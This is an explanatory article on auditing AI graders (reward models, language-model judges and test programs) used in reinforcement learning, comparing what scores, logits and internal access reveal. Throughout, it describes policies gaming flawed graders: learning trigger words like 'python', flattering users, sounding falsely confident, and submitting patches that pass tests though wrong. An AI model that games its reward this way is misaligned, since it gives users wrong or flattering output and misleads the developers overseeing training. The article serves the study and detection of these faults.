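# Auditing AI Graders: Which Questions Need White-Box Access and Which Need Only Scores

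## Graders and the kinds of access an auditor can have

Developers finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to prompts, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a neural network trained on human preferences, a second language model with marking instructions in its prompt, or an ordinary program that runs tests. In each case, the policy learns to produce what the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developer intended.

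In an audit of a grader, someone outside the developer checks, for example, whether it accepts wrong answers, rewards flattery, or always favors answers containing some phrase. What an auditor can find out depends on what the developer shares, and developers are reluctant to share much. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute this reluctance to trade secrets and private data. They describe a narrow investigation that took place after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, seven questions agreed in advance, and no way to query the main model involved. That model was a policy rather than a grader, but an auditor of graders would have to negotiate over the same terms, so it helps to know beforehand which questions can be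 answered from scores alone and which require access to the grader's internals.

### How a fault in the grader becomes a habit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, shows how little the policy has to go on. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers, the grader gives each answer a reward r, and answer number i gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

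Here std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. An answer's quality affects this formula only through the reward, so if the grader accepts a wrong answer, the update treats it like a right one.

Some errors do fairly little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates random errors, whose rate depends only on whether the answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some other feature of the answer, such as its format. If ρ⁺ is the false positive rate (the share of incorrect answers the grader accepts) and ρ⁻ is the false negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects), random errors multiply the training signal by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, one language-model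 judge had a ρ⁺ of 33.6% and a ρ⁻ of 16.2%, so J was about 0.5. For a rule-based checker with no false positives and a ρ⁻ of 10.4%, J is about 0.9. If the judge's errors were random, a policy trained on it would still learn the right behavior, but at roughly half speed.

A grader's errors are often not random, and a policy trained against the grader can learn to exploit them. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a doctored checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Such faults can also arise without anyone planting them. In another study, a judge tended to reward the stock openings of a reasoned answer, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

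Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such errors gain ground. They divide answers into correct ones (G), wrongly accepted ones (H) and rejected ones (N), and for each group they take the direction s in which a change to the policy's weights makes that group more likely. With q for the share of wrongly accepted answers among all accepted answers, q grows exactly when

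(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so the errors a policy already makes contribute to further errors. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. When it is negative enough, it limits the errors. The derivation assumes smooth, noiseless training and a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer, so it explains a tendency but can't predict the outcome of a particular run.

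OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from a commercial product. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". But mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI identified the signal by comparing the scores of saved outputs with and without the words, which requires no access to a grader's internals. It does require someone to think of checking for those words, and in this case a safety researcher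 had happened to notice a few mentions of "goblin".

### Reward models, judges and checking programs

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its builders usually start from an existing language model, which processes text in layers and represents each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. They take the last layer's hidden state at the final token, h, and multiply it by a learned list of weights, W. In the notation of *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), with x for the prompt and y for the answer:

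r(x, y) = h(x, y) · W

Everything the network has computed about the answer therefore ends up as a position along one direction in the last layer. To train the model, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, y⁺ over y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability of that choice:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / (exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

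where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Training then minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which is about 0.693 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the preferred answer pulls ahead. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) follows this recipe closely, with a linear readout on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a single pass through the preference data. There are variations. *OR Else* (2026) puts a small network in place of the linear readout, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers reward models that score every token or every step of the reasoning.

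The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. As *OR Else* points out, the zero of the scale therefore has no fixed meaning. This matters to auditors because any rule such as "accept above 1" is a separate decision that somebody made after training.

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to mark answers. In OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a product the company is withdrawing, a developer writes the marking instructions, picks a model and sets a range. The judge returns a number and its reasoning steps, and any output that is not a number counts as 0. Many judges use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that each get a yes or a no. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores the signs of the weights, adds up those for good features present and bad features avoided, and divides by the total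 of all the weights. If a rubric has good features worth 3 and 1 and a bad feature worth −1, an answer that misses the smaller good feature and avoids the bad one gets (3 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. An answer with all three features also gets 0.8, so an auditor can't tell from the score alone which of the two happened.

A checking program compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the submitted code against tests. It has no weights, and anyone with the source code can read exactly what it does, but it can still grade incorrectly. According to Gupta and Joshi, answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form ("0.5" for "1/2"), while test suites err by accepting bad code. They report that an attacker allowed several attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

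Developers also combine different kinds of grader. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a judge, which scores five qualities from 1 to 5, with a checking program at a ratio of nine to one. The program is included to guard against gaming of the judge. An auditor who sees only the combined reward has to guess which part produced it.

### A toy grader

Real graders are too complicated to work through by hand, so a small invented one will serve as the running example:

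score = 2 × correct + 0.8 × flattering + 6 × rare phrase

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The verdict is "accept" when the score is above 1. Eight kinds of answer are possible:

| Answer | Score without the rare phrase | Verdict | Score with the rare phrase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 0 | reject | 6 | accept |
| Wrong, flattering | 0.8 | reject | 6.8 | accept |
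| Correct, plain | 2 | accept | 8 | accept |
| Correct, flattering | 2.8 | accept | 8.8 | accept |

The Bradley-Terry formula translates the weights into rater preferences. When two answers are otherwise equal, a gap of 0.8 corresponds to raters picking the flattering one 69% of the time. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88%, and a gap of 6 to 99.75%.

Now suppose that an auditor gets only verdicts. As long as the rare phrase is absent, the grader looks clean: it rejects wrong answers at 0 and at 0.8, and accepts correct ones at 2 and at 2.8. Flattery never changes a verdict, so no number of verdicts will reveal it. Two numerical scores will. The auditor submits the same answer with and without a compliment, subtracts, and gets 0.8. (The concealment also hangs on where the threshold sits. At 0.5, flattering wrong answers would pass and the verdicts would give the game away.)

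A term in the grader's score that never changes a verdict has no effect on a policy trained on verdicts. If the policy trains on the scores, the term matters a lot, most of all on hard questions. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt and all four are wrong, two plain and two flattering. The verdicts are identical, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The scores are 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the flattering answers get an advantage of +1 and the plain ones −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a small preference full weight, and the policy learns only to flatter. OpenAI advises developers to use a smooth score rather than pass or fail, because it shows the optimizer which changes help. A developer who follows that advice but shows auditors only verdicts gives them less information than the training algorithm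 gets.

The rare phrase is worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard result for training that maximizes reward while penalizing distance from the starting policy. At the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the toy grader, flattery multiplies an answer's odds by e^(0.8β) and the rare phrase multiplies them by e^(6β). Suppose the phrase starts out in one answer in a million, independently of the other two features. At β = 2 it appears in 14% of answers, and at β = 3 in more than 98%. A real policy may not reach this ideal optimum, because the grader can't reward the phrase until the policy happens to write it.

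### What leaves the lab at each tier

Access to a grader comes in five tiers, best defined by what the developer gives the auditor. Each tier normally includes the ones before it.

1. Scores: the final number or verdict for each answer. If a judge writes out its reasons, those are output too and belong here.
2. Logits: the raw numbers that a judge gives each possible next token before they become probabilities. When the verdict is "yes", they show how close "no" came.
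3. Activations: the internal numbers that the grader computes while processing an answer. The auditor can read them but not change them.
4. Gradients and weights: how much the score would change for a small change in an input, an activation or a weight, and the weights themselves. A developer can release gradients and keep the weights. Once the weights are out, so is the grader, unless the audit runs somewhere like a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer.
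5. Interventions: the results after the auditor has changed an activation, a weight or the grader's role in training, for instance by training one policy with the grader and one without. At this tier something also has to travel into the lab, namely the auditor's changes.

White-box access covers the last three tiers. The tiers fit judges best. A standard reward model doesn't predict next tokens, and its score is its only raw output, so the second tier adds nothing for it. A checking program has none of the internals, so its source code takes their place.

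Access also depends on whether the auditor can choose the queries. Goyal and colleagues treat the number of queries as a resource separate from depth of access, but some auditors may have only a list of past scores. An auditor with such a list for the toy grader can't add a compliment to an answer and compare the scores. If the flattering answers on the list also happen to be correct more often, the auditor can't easily separate the two effects, and if the rare phrase never occurs, the list contains no evidence of the 6. However, past scores cover what the policy actually wrote in training, including tricks that no auditor would have invented. They also come from the grader as it was during training, whereas an auditor who queries it today may be testing a version that the developer has since changed.

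There is also a limit that no quantity of past scores removes. Moya and colleagues proved that the record of prompts, answers and rewards, even with all the policy's parameters and gradients added, looks the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. Someone has to establish separately which answers are correct. Auditors who write their own queries can start from answers whose correctness they already know. Those with a list must check the answers on it, which requires that the developer hand over the answers and not just the scores. (Other training records, such as code and preference data, raise questions of their own.)

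### Black, grey and white boxes

Most writing on audits uses coarser terms, and all of it concerns AI models in general, not graders. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) is the usual starting point. It defines black-box access as sending queries and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is unrestricted and includes fine-tuning (training the model further). The paper also defines "de facto white-box" access, where the auditor can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights, and "outside-the-box" access to code, data and documentation.

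Two schemes from 2026 use the same colour labels but define them differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and reserves white-box for gradients, changing activations, and fine-tuning toward an objective the auditor sets. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), written for investigators who arrive after an incident, defines grey-box as access to logs, prompts and other deployment records, but no internals.

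| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | grey | grey | not placed |
| A view of activations | grey, if limited | grey | white |
| Fine-tuning on own data | white | grey | not placed |
| Training data | outside the box | a separate scale for information | white |

Even within one scheme, "grey-box" can be ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues turn their categories into three access levels and describe the middle one as grey-box. That level includes token probabilities and fine-tuning but not activations, although their own table lists viewing activations as grey-box. A developer that promises an auditor "grey-box access" to a reward model could be offering its hidden states, the right to retrain it, or old logs.

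## What scores alone can settle

An auditor who can query a grader and see its scores can answer any question about the scores themselves. These questions include how often the grader scores the right answer highest, whether it scores one group of answers higher than another on average, how much a score shifts when one attribute of an answer changes, and whether the score holds steady when only the wording changes.

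### Accuracy on known cases

To measure accuracy, an auditor has the grader score answers already labeled good or bad and counts how often the good answer to a prompt gets the highest score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a widely used test of this kind, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The team put much of their work into verifying the labels. For factual questions, they kept an answer only when two language models independently agreed on whether it was accurate. They used programs to check whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and they checked every mathematics item by hand.

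Some of the questions have several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Checking this requires numeric scores rather than verdicts.

In one set of 2025 benchmark results, the best reward model averaged 84.1%, but it scored 98.4% on recognizing on-topic answers and only 66.3% on precise instructions, so an auditor should ask for the breakdown as well as the average. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists a newer benchmark for document-length answers and another that tests whether a reward model follows a particular user's preferences.

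### Averages and matched pairs

Measuring a bias between groups requires only scores, because the bias is a difference between two averages. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries improved the estimate of such a gap far more than access to internals did, though they studied small classifiers rather than graders. Shapira and colleagues compared average scores to test public reward models for sycophancy. For each prompt containing a user's misconception, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On a significant share of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher mean score.

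A difference in averages can mislead, though. If the agreeing answers also happen to be shorter or better formatted, the gap includes the effect of length and formatting. A matched-pair test deals with this by editing a single attribute and leaving the rest of the answer alone:

1. Sample n prompts with answers.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the target attribute changes, for instance by adding flattery.
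3. Score both versions and subtract: δ = score with the attribute − score without it.
4. Average the n differences.
5. Report a 95% interval, mean(δ) ± 1.96 · s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences.

In the toy grader, every pair would give exactly 0.8 for flattery, but a real grader's differences vary from answer to answer. With 400 pairs, a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.0, well above zero. Both versions answer the same question equally well, so subtracting their scores cancels the effects of question difficulty and answer correctness.

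Step 2 is the weak point because language models also fix things they weren't asked to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* using movie reviews, whose scores should not depend on whether they start with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Taken at face value, this pair would mean that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

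Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The auditor takes the rewritten review, has the model put the vowel back, and compares the two rewrites with each other:

δ = r(x, y″) − r(x, y′)

where x is the prompt, y′ is the answer rewritten without the attribute, and y″ is y′ rewritten to restore it. In the example y″ also scored −5.6, so the difference is zero, as it should be. Across the whole dataset the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they planted, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted away from it. The method does rest on assumptions. The unwanted edits must be equally likely in both directions of rewriting, and their effect on the score must simply add to that of the attribute. It is also cheap: both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

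For several top-ranked reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the well-known "length bias" may be an artifact of how people measured it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the double rewrite to four reward models and three language-model judges, with 100 queries each for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The models favored the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. With only 100 pairs, a single model's 60% would have a confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, so the length result is much less secure than the list result.

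Three people also judged each pair. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of pairs. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Scores can show that a grader has a preference, but judging whether that preference is a fault requires a standard from outside the grader, which white-box access would not provide.

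An auditor also cannot assume which way a bias runs. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader in the ranking by Malik and colleagues. For grade-school mathematics problems, it paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (about 170 words), and then with a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the bias toward longer answers, picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

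Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried this hedge. When both versions were wrong, every model tended to score the confident one higher. Training on such scores would reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss biases that emerge after a repair. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers suppress a grader's preference for length, training pressure can move to features that correlate with length, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. An auditor who re-tests only length would miss this shift and report success.

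### Edits that should change nothing

The same method can test consistency. The auditor makes an edit that should not change the score, such as a paraphrase, and any difference counts against the grader. *reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 kinds of such edits to RewardBench, an earlier accuracy benchmark, and measures how much accuracy falls. Accuracy fell substantially across models, and the order of the models changed, so a ranking based on the original wording may not hold after a paraphrase. Some of the edits imitate the noise of everyday text and may not preserve the meaning perfectly, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out, so a changed score is not always a mistake.

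### Scoring every one-word answer

All of these tests start from an attribute the auditor has already thought of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limitation for single-token answers by scoring every token in the model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using each token as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

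The rankings differed a lot, even between models from the same developer. One had words for love and wonder at the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. Another had "freedom" first, and its lowest places went mostly to fragments of computer code. (Some of the variation follows the language model from which each reward model started.)

Common words tended to score higher in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the "greatest" thing, in all ten for "best", and in seven for "worst". Since positive words are more common in English, Christian and colleagues then controlled for each word's emotional tone. The effect was then significant in eight models for "worst" and five for "greatest", but in only two for "best". So frequency seems to affect scores independently of tone, though less consistently than it appeared to before the control.

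The prompt's framing also affected the scores. When the prompt asked for the best or greatest thing, scores separated mildly positive words from strongly positive ones more sharply than they separated mildly negative words from strongly negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. Noncommittal words such as "depends" scored well on both "best" and "worst" prompts, and many tokens scored badly on both, so the scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of those for "best".

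The most troubling results concern identity groups. One model ranked "homosexuals" almost last in its entire vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" prompt. For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues used a website where 12,515 users had compared more than 7,000 people, things and concepts in pairs. The site's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked the term 6,591st on average. The comparison is rough because the users were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. A complete ranking reveals the pattern, which a few hand-picked test words might have missed.

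An auditor can score every possible answer only when answers are one token long. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, and no auditor will score them all. For longer answers, the team used a gradient-guided search, which requires more than scores.

### How many samples a rare fault needs

Once the possible answers are too many to score, the auditor has to sample. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of the answers, and the auditor draws n of them independently at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the fault at least once with probability 1 − d, the auditor needs

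(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ d

Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, gives

n ≥ ln(1/d) / p, approximately.

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3. If the toy grader's rare phrase occurs in one answer in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 samples to be 95% confident of seeing it at least once. For 99% confidence, the auditor needs about 460,000.

An auditor with numerical scores would at least notice the phrase when it came up, because it adds 6 points. Having only verdicts makes this harder, because the phrase changes the verdict only on wrong answers. The auditor must also know which answers are wrong, and if half of them are, the requirement doubles to 600,000.

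The formula also implies that if an auditor finds no instance of a fault in n random samples, they can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 3/n of the answers. For a test with 1,865 prompts, the size of RewardBench 2, that limit is about one in 620.

A fault that rare can still matter, because training may well sample more answers than the auditor does. A training run that scored ten million answers would include the phrase about 100 times. Under GRPO, if one answer in a group of eight has the phrase and the other seven tie at a lower score, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6, the largest possible in a group of that size. At the ideal optimum described earlier, with β = 2, a phrase that began in one answer in 100,000 would appear in 62% of answers.

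*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It proves, for a simplified policy, that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect the result of training up to a given time. But the probability threshold shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Together, the two results suggest that a rare fault can stay harmless through a short run and still come to dominate a long one. To choose n sensibly, an auditor therefore needs to know roughly how long the developer plans to train.

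The bound applies to blind sampling. An auditor who suspects the phrase needs a single matched pair to expose it.

### Why the answers should come from the policy

Everything above holds for the collection of answers the auditor samples from. During training, the grader scores only what the policy writes, which may differ from a benchmark's answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out how much this difference matters and found that accuracy is not the only thing to measure.

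They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. It ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. Reward variance captures the gap: for two answers y and y′ drawn independently from the policy,

Var = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where E stands for the average over such draws. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still give all the policy's likely answers nearly the same score. The training signal is then almost flat. Razin and colleagues prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold.

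The experiment testing the theory trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models, using a strong public reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. Some of the reward models were trained on the policy's own answers and others on an existing dataset. Another ranked answers exactly as the stand-in did, but with smaller gaps between the scores. All scores were put on the same scale before their variances were compared.

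| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned only from dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ordering, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect orderer improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy does not always correlate negatively. The other two rows are more relevant to an auditor. The reward model in the second row is 13 points more accurate than the one in the first on dataset answers, but 7 points less accurate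 on the policy's answers. Reward models with this profile were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, where the score rises while true quality falls.

Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because an inaccurate reward model eventually stops helping and can start doing harm. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one policy can be nearly useless for another.

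The main experiment used RLOO. GRPO may behave differently because, unlike RLOO, it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small gaps between scores. But dividing also magnifies noise, and there is some evidence that nearly constant scores cause trouble under GRPO too. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that had strong accuracy on a fixed set of test answers but gave almost the same score to every answer within a group. Training with a smaller judge of the same type, whose scores varied more, produced a better policy. The comparison of scores covers just eight groups of four answers per judge, so it is suggestive at best.

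Larger comparisons also find that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to training results. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on their benchmark and performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. With PPO, a common training algorithm, the benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy because they came from a different base model. For individual users' preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports weak rank correlations, from 0.03 to 0.37, between three benchmarks and PPO results.

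Shang and colleagues tried to fix the accuracy measure. Their version does not penalize a misordered pair when the worse answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt, since training will generally not push the policy toward such an answer. Computing it requires only scores on the policy's own answers. Over 13 reward models and four small policies, it usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. An auditor working from scores should therefore ask for a sample of the policy's answers and report the spread of scores along with the accuracy, but should not promise to predict how the training run will go.

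### Why the grader gave that score

A matched pair measures how much an edit changes the score, but not which part of the edit caused the change. One of the sycophantic rewrites in Bharadwaj and colleagues begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" If it scores higher than the plain version, the cause could be the agreement, the enthusiasm or the exclamation mark. More pairs can separate these, for example by adding an exclamation mark to a neutral answer, but each new pair tests only an explanation the auditor has already thought of. Two graders that work differently inside can also give identical scores on every answer in the test and then different scores on a new one.

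Scores alone also can't identify the cause of the identity-group results. Christian and colleagues suspect a side effect of training against harmful content, in which names of minority groups appear mostly in answers that people rejected. That would fit the scores, but so would a prejudice already present in the underlying language model. The first problem would call for new preference data, and the second for a different starting model.

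## What token probabilities add

Logits add a lot for a judge that answers "yes" or "no", because they show how much probability the judge gave the other answer. A scalar reward model's score is already a continuous number, so logits add little, although those of the language model it was trained from can help explain the scores.

### The logit gap

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, define a judge's logit gap as

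F = z_no − z_yes

where z_no and z_yes are the logits of the two words at the point where the verdict appears. The judge says "no" when F is positive. If the auditor ignores all other tokens, the probability of "yes" is

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^F)

A gap of 6 gives a 0.25% chance of "yes", and a gap of 0.1 gives 47.5%. The more likely word is "no" both times, but the answer with the gap of 0.1 is a near-miss, and a slightly different wording might have passed. (Judges may spell the word "Yes", "yes" or "YES", so Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the spellings on each side.)

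The toy grader becomes a judge of this kind if F = 1 − score, which leaves the threshold where it was:

| Answer, without the rare phrase | Logit gap F | p(yes) | More likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 1.0 | 27% | no |
| Wrong, flattering | 0.2 | 45% | no |
| Correct, plain | −1.0 | 73% | yes |
| Correct, flattering | −1.8 | 86% | yes |

If the judge always prints the more likely word, its preference for flattery still doesn't show in its verdicts, but an auditor can measure the full preference of 0.8 from the logits for one matched pair.

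Some developers sample the verdict from the judge's token probabilities. Flattery then raises a wrong answer's chance of a reward from 27% to 45%, and the policy will learn from that difference. An auditor without logits could still measure the effect by requesting the same verdict repeatedly, but estimating one probability to within a percentage point takes up to about 9,600 queries, compared with one query when logits are available.

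Like numerical scores, logits expose the rare phrase on correct answers as well as wrong ones, so an auditor with logits needs half as large a sample as one with only verdicts. Li and colleagues also found that searches guided by a judge's probabilities turn up more wrongly accepted answers than hand-made lists do.

Gulati and Wunder had three open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. The AUROC of p(yes) for separating correct answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. A reviewer who checked the 5% of answers with the lowest p(yes) would have caught between 8% and 31% of the errors, compared with 5% for a random check. In the test that produced the 8% figure, almost half the answers were wrong, so any 5% of them could have contained at most about a tenth of the errors. The results might be better or worse for a judge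 that scores another model's answers.

### Scoring from the whole distribution

Many judges give marks instead of verdicts, and their logits can be used to calculate the probability of every possible mark. Suppose a judge assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8 for one answer, and 60% to a 7 and 40% to a 4 for another. It prints 7 for both, but the probability-weighted average marks are 7.4 and 5.8.

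Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's average mark, weighted by token probability, with its most likely mark. The average mark agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. Much of the difference came from ties. On a nine-point scale, the most likely marks tied on 17% of answer pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average mark was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On a 99-point scale, the most likely marks still tied on 20% and 24% of pairs, respectively.

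An auditor who sees only printed marks would miss these slight preferences. The preferences matter if the developer trains on average marks, because GRPO can magnify a difference of a few hundredths, just as it magnified flattery in the toy grader. The auditor should ask whether the training code uses printed or average marks.

### Overconfident judges

A judge is well calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with 80% probability, about 80% are right. Checking this requires the judge's probabilities and a set of known answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the probabilities implied by a judge's logits with those the judge wrote when asked, using 490 pairs of answers. The logit probabilities were off by 0.27 on average, and the written ones by 0.12. In the pairs where the logits gave one answer an average 3% chance of winning, that answer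 won 31% of the time. In this test, asking the judge for its probabilities, which needs only ordinary output access, gave better calibration than using its logits.

*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that when a judge has to answer in a structured format, the probability of its verdict token tends to exceed 0.999, which leaves too little variation to rank verdicts by. For three judges from the Qwen3.5 family, the probability tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones (AUROC 0.32 to 0.49), so an auditor who used low probability to find doubtful verdicts would have done worse than picking at random.

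Calibration also gives a finer definition of bias. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes a group of cases, such as pairs where one answer is much longer, splits it into bands by the judge's probability, and reports the worst average error in any band:

bias = max over bands of | average(Y − f) |

Here f is the judge's probability that a given answer wins, and Y is 1 if people preferred that answer and 0 if not. Suppose that in half the pairs the judge gives the longer answer a 90% chance and people prefer it 70% of the time. In the other half, the judge gives it a 10% chance and people prefer it 30% of the time. The average of Y − f is −0.2 in the first half and +0.2 in the second. These errors cancel over the whole group, so the judge looks unbiased about length even though it is off by 20 points in each half.

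### When the first token is not the verdict

All of this assumes that the auditor reads the logits at the right position. The quickest method is to compare the logits for "yes" and "no" at the first token of the judge's response, or for "X" and "Y" if the judge is choosing between two answers. But if the judge would have started with "Let me compare", this method compares the logits of two words it was not about to write.

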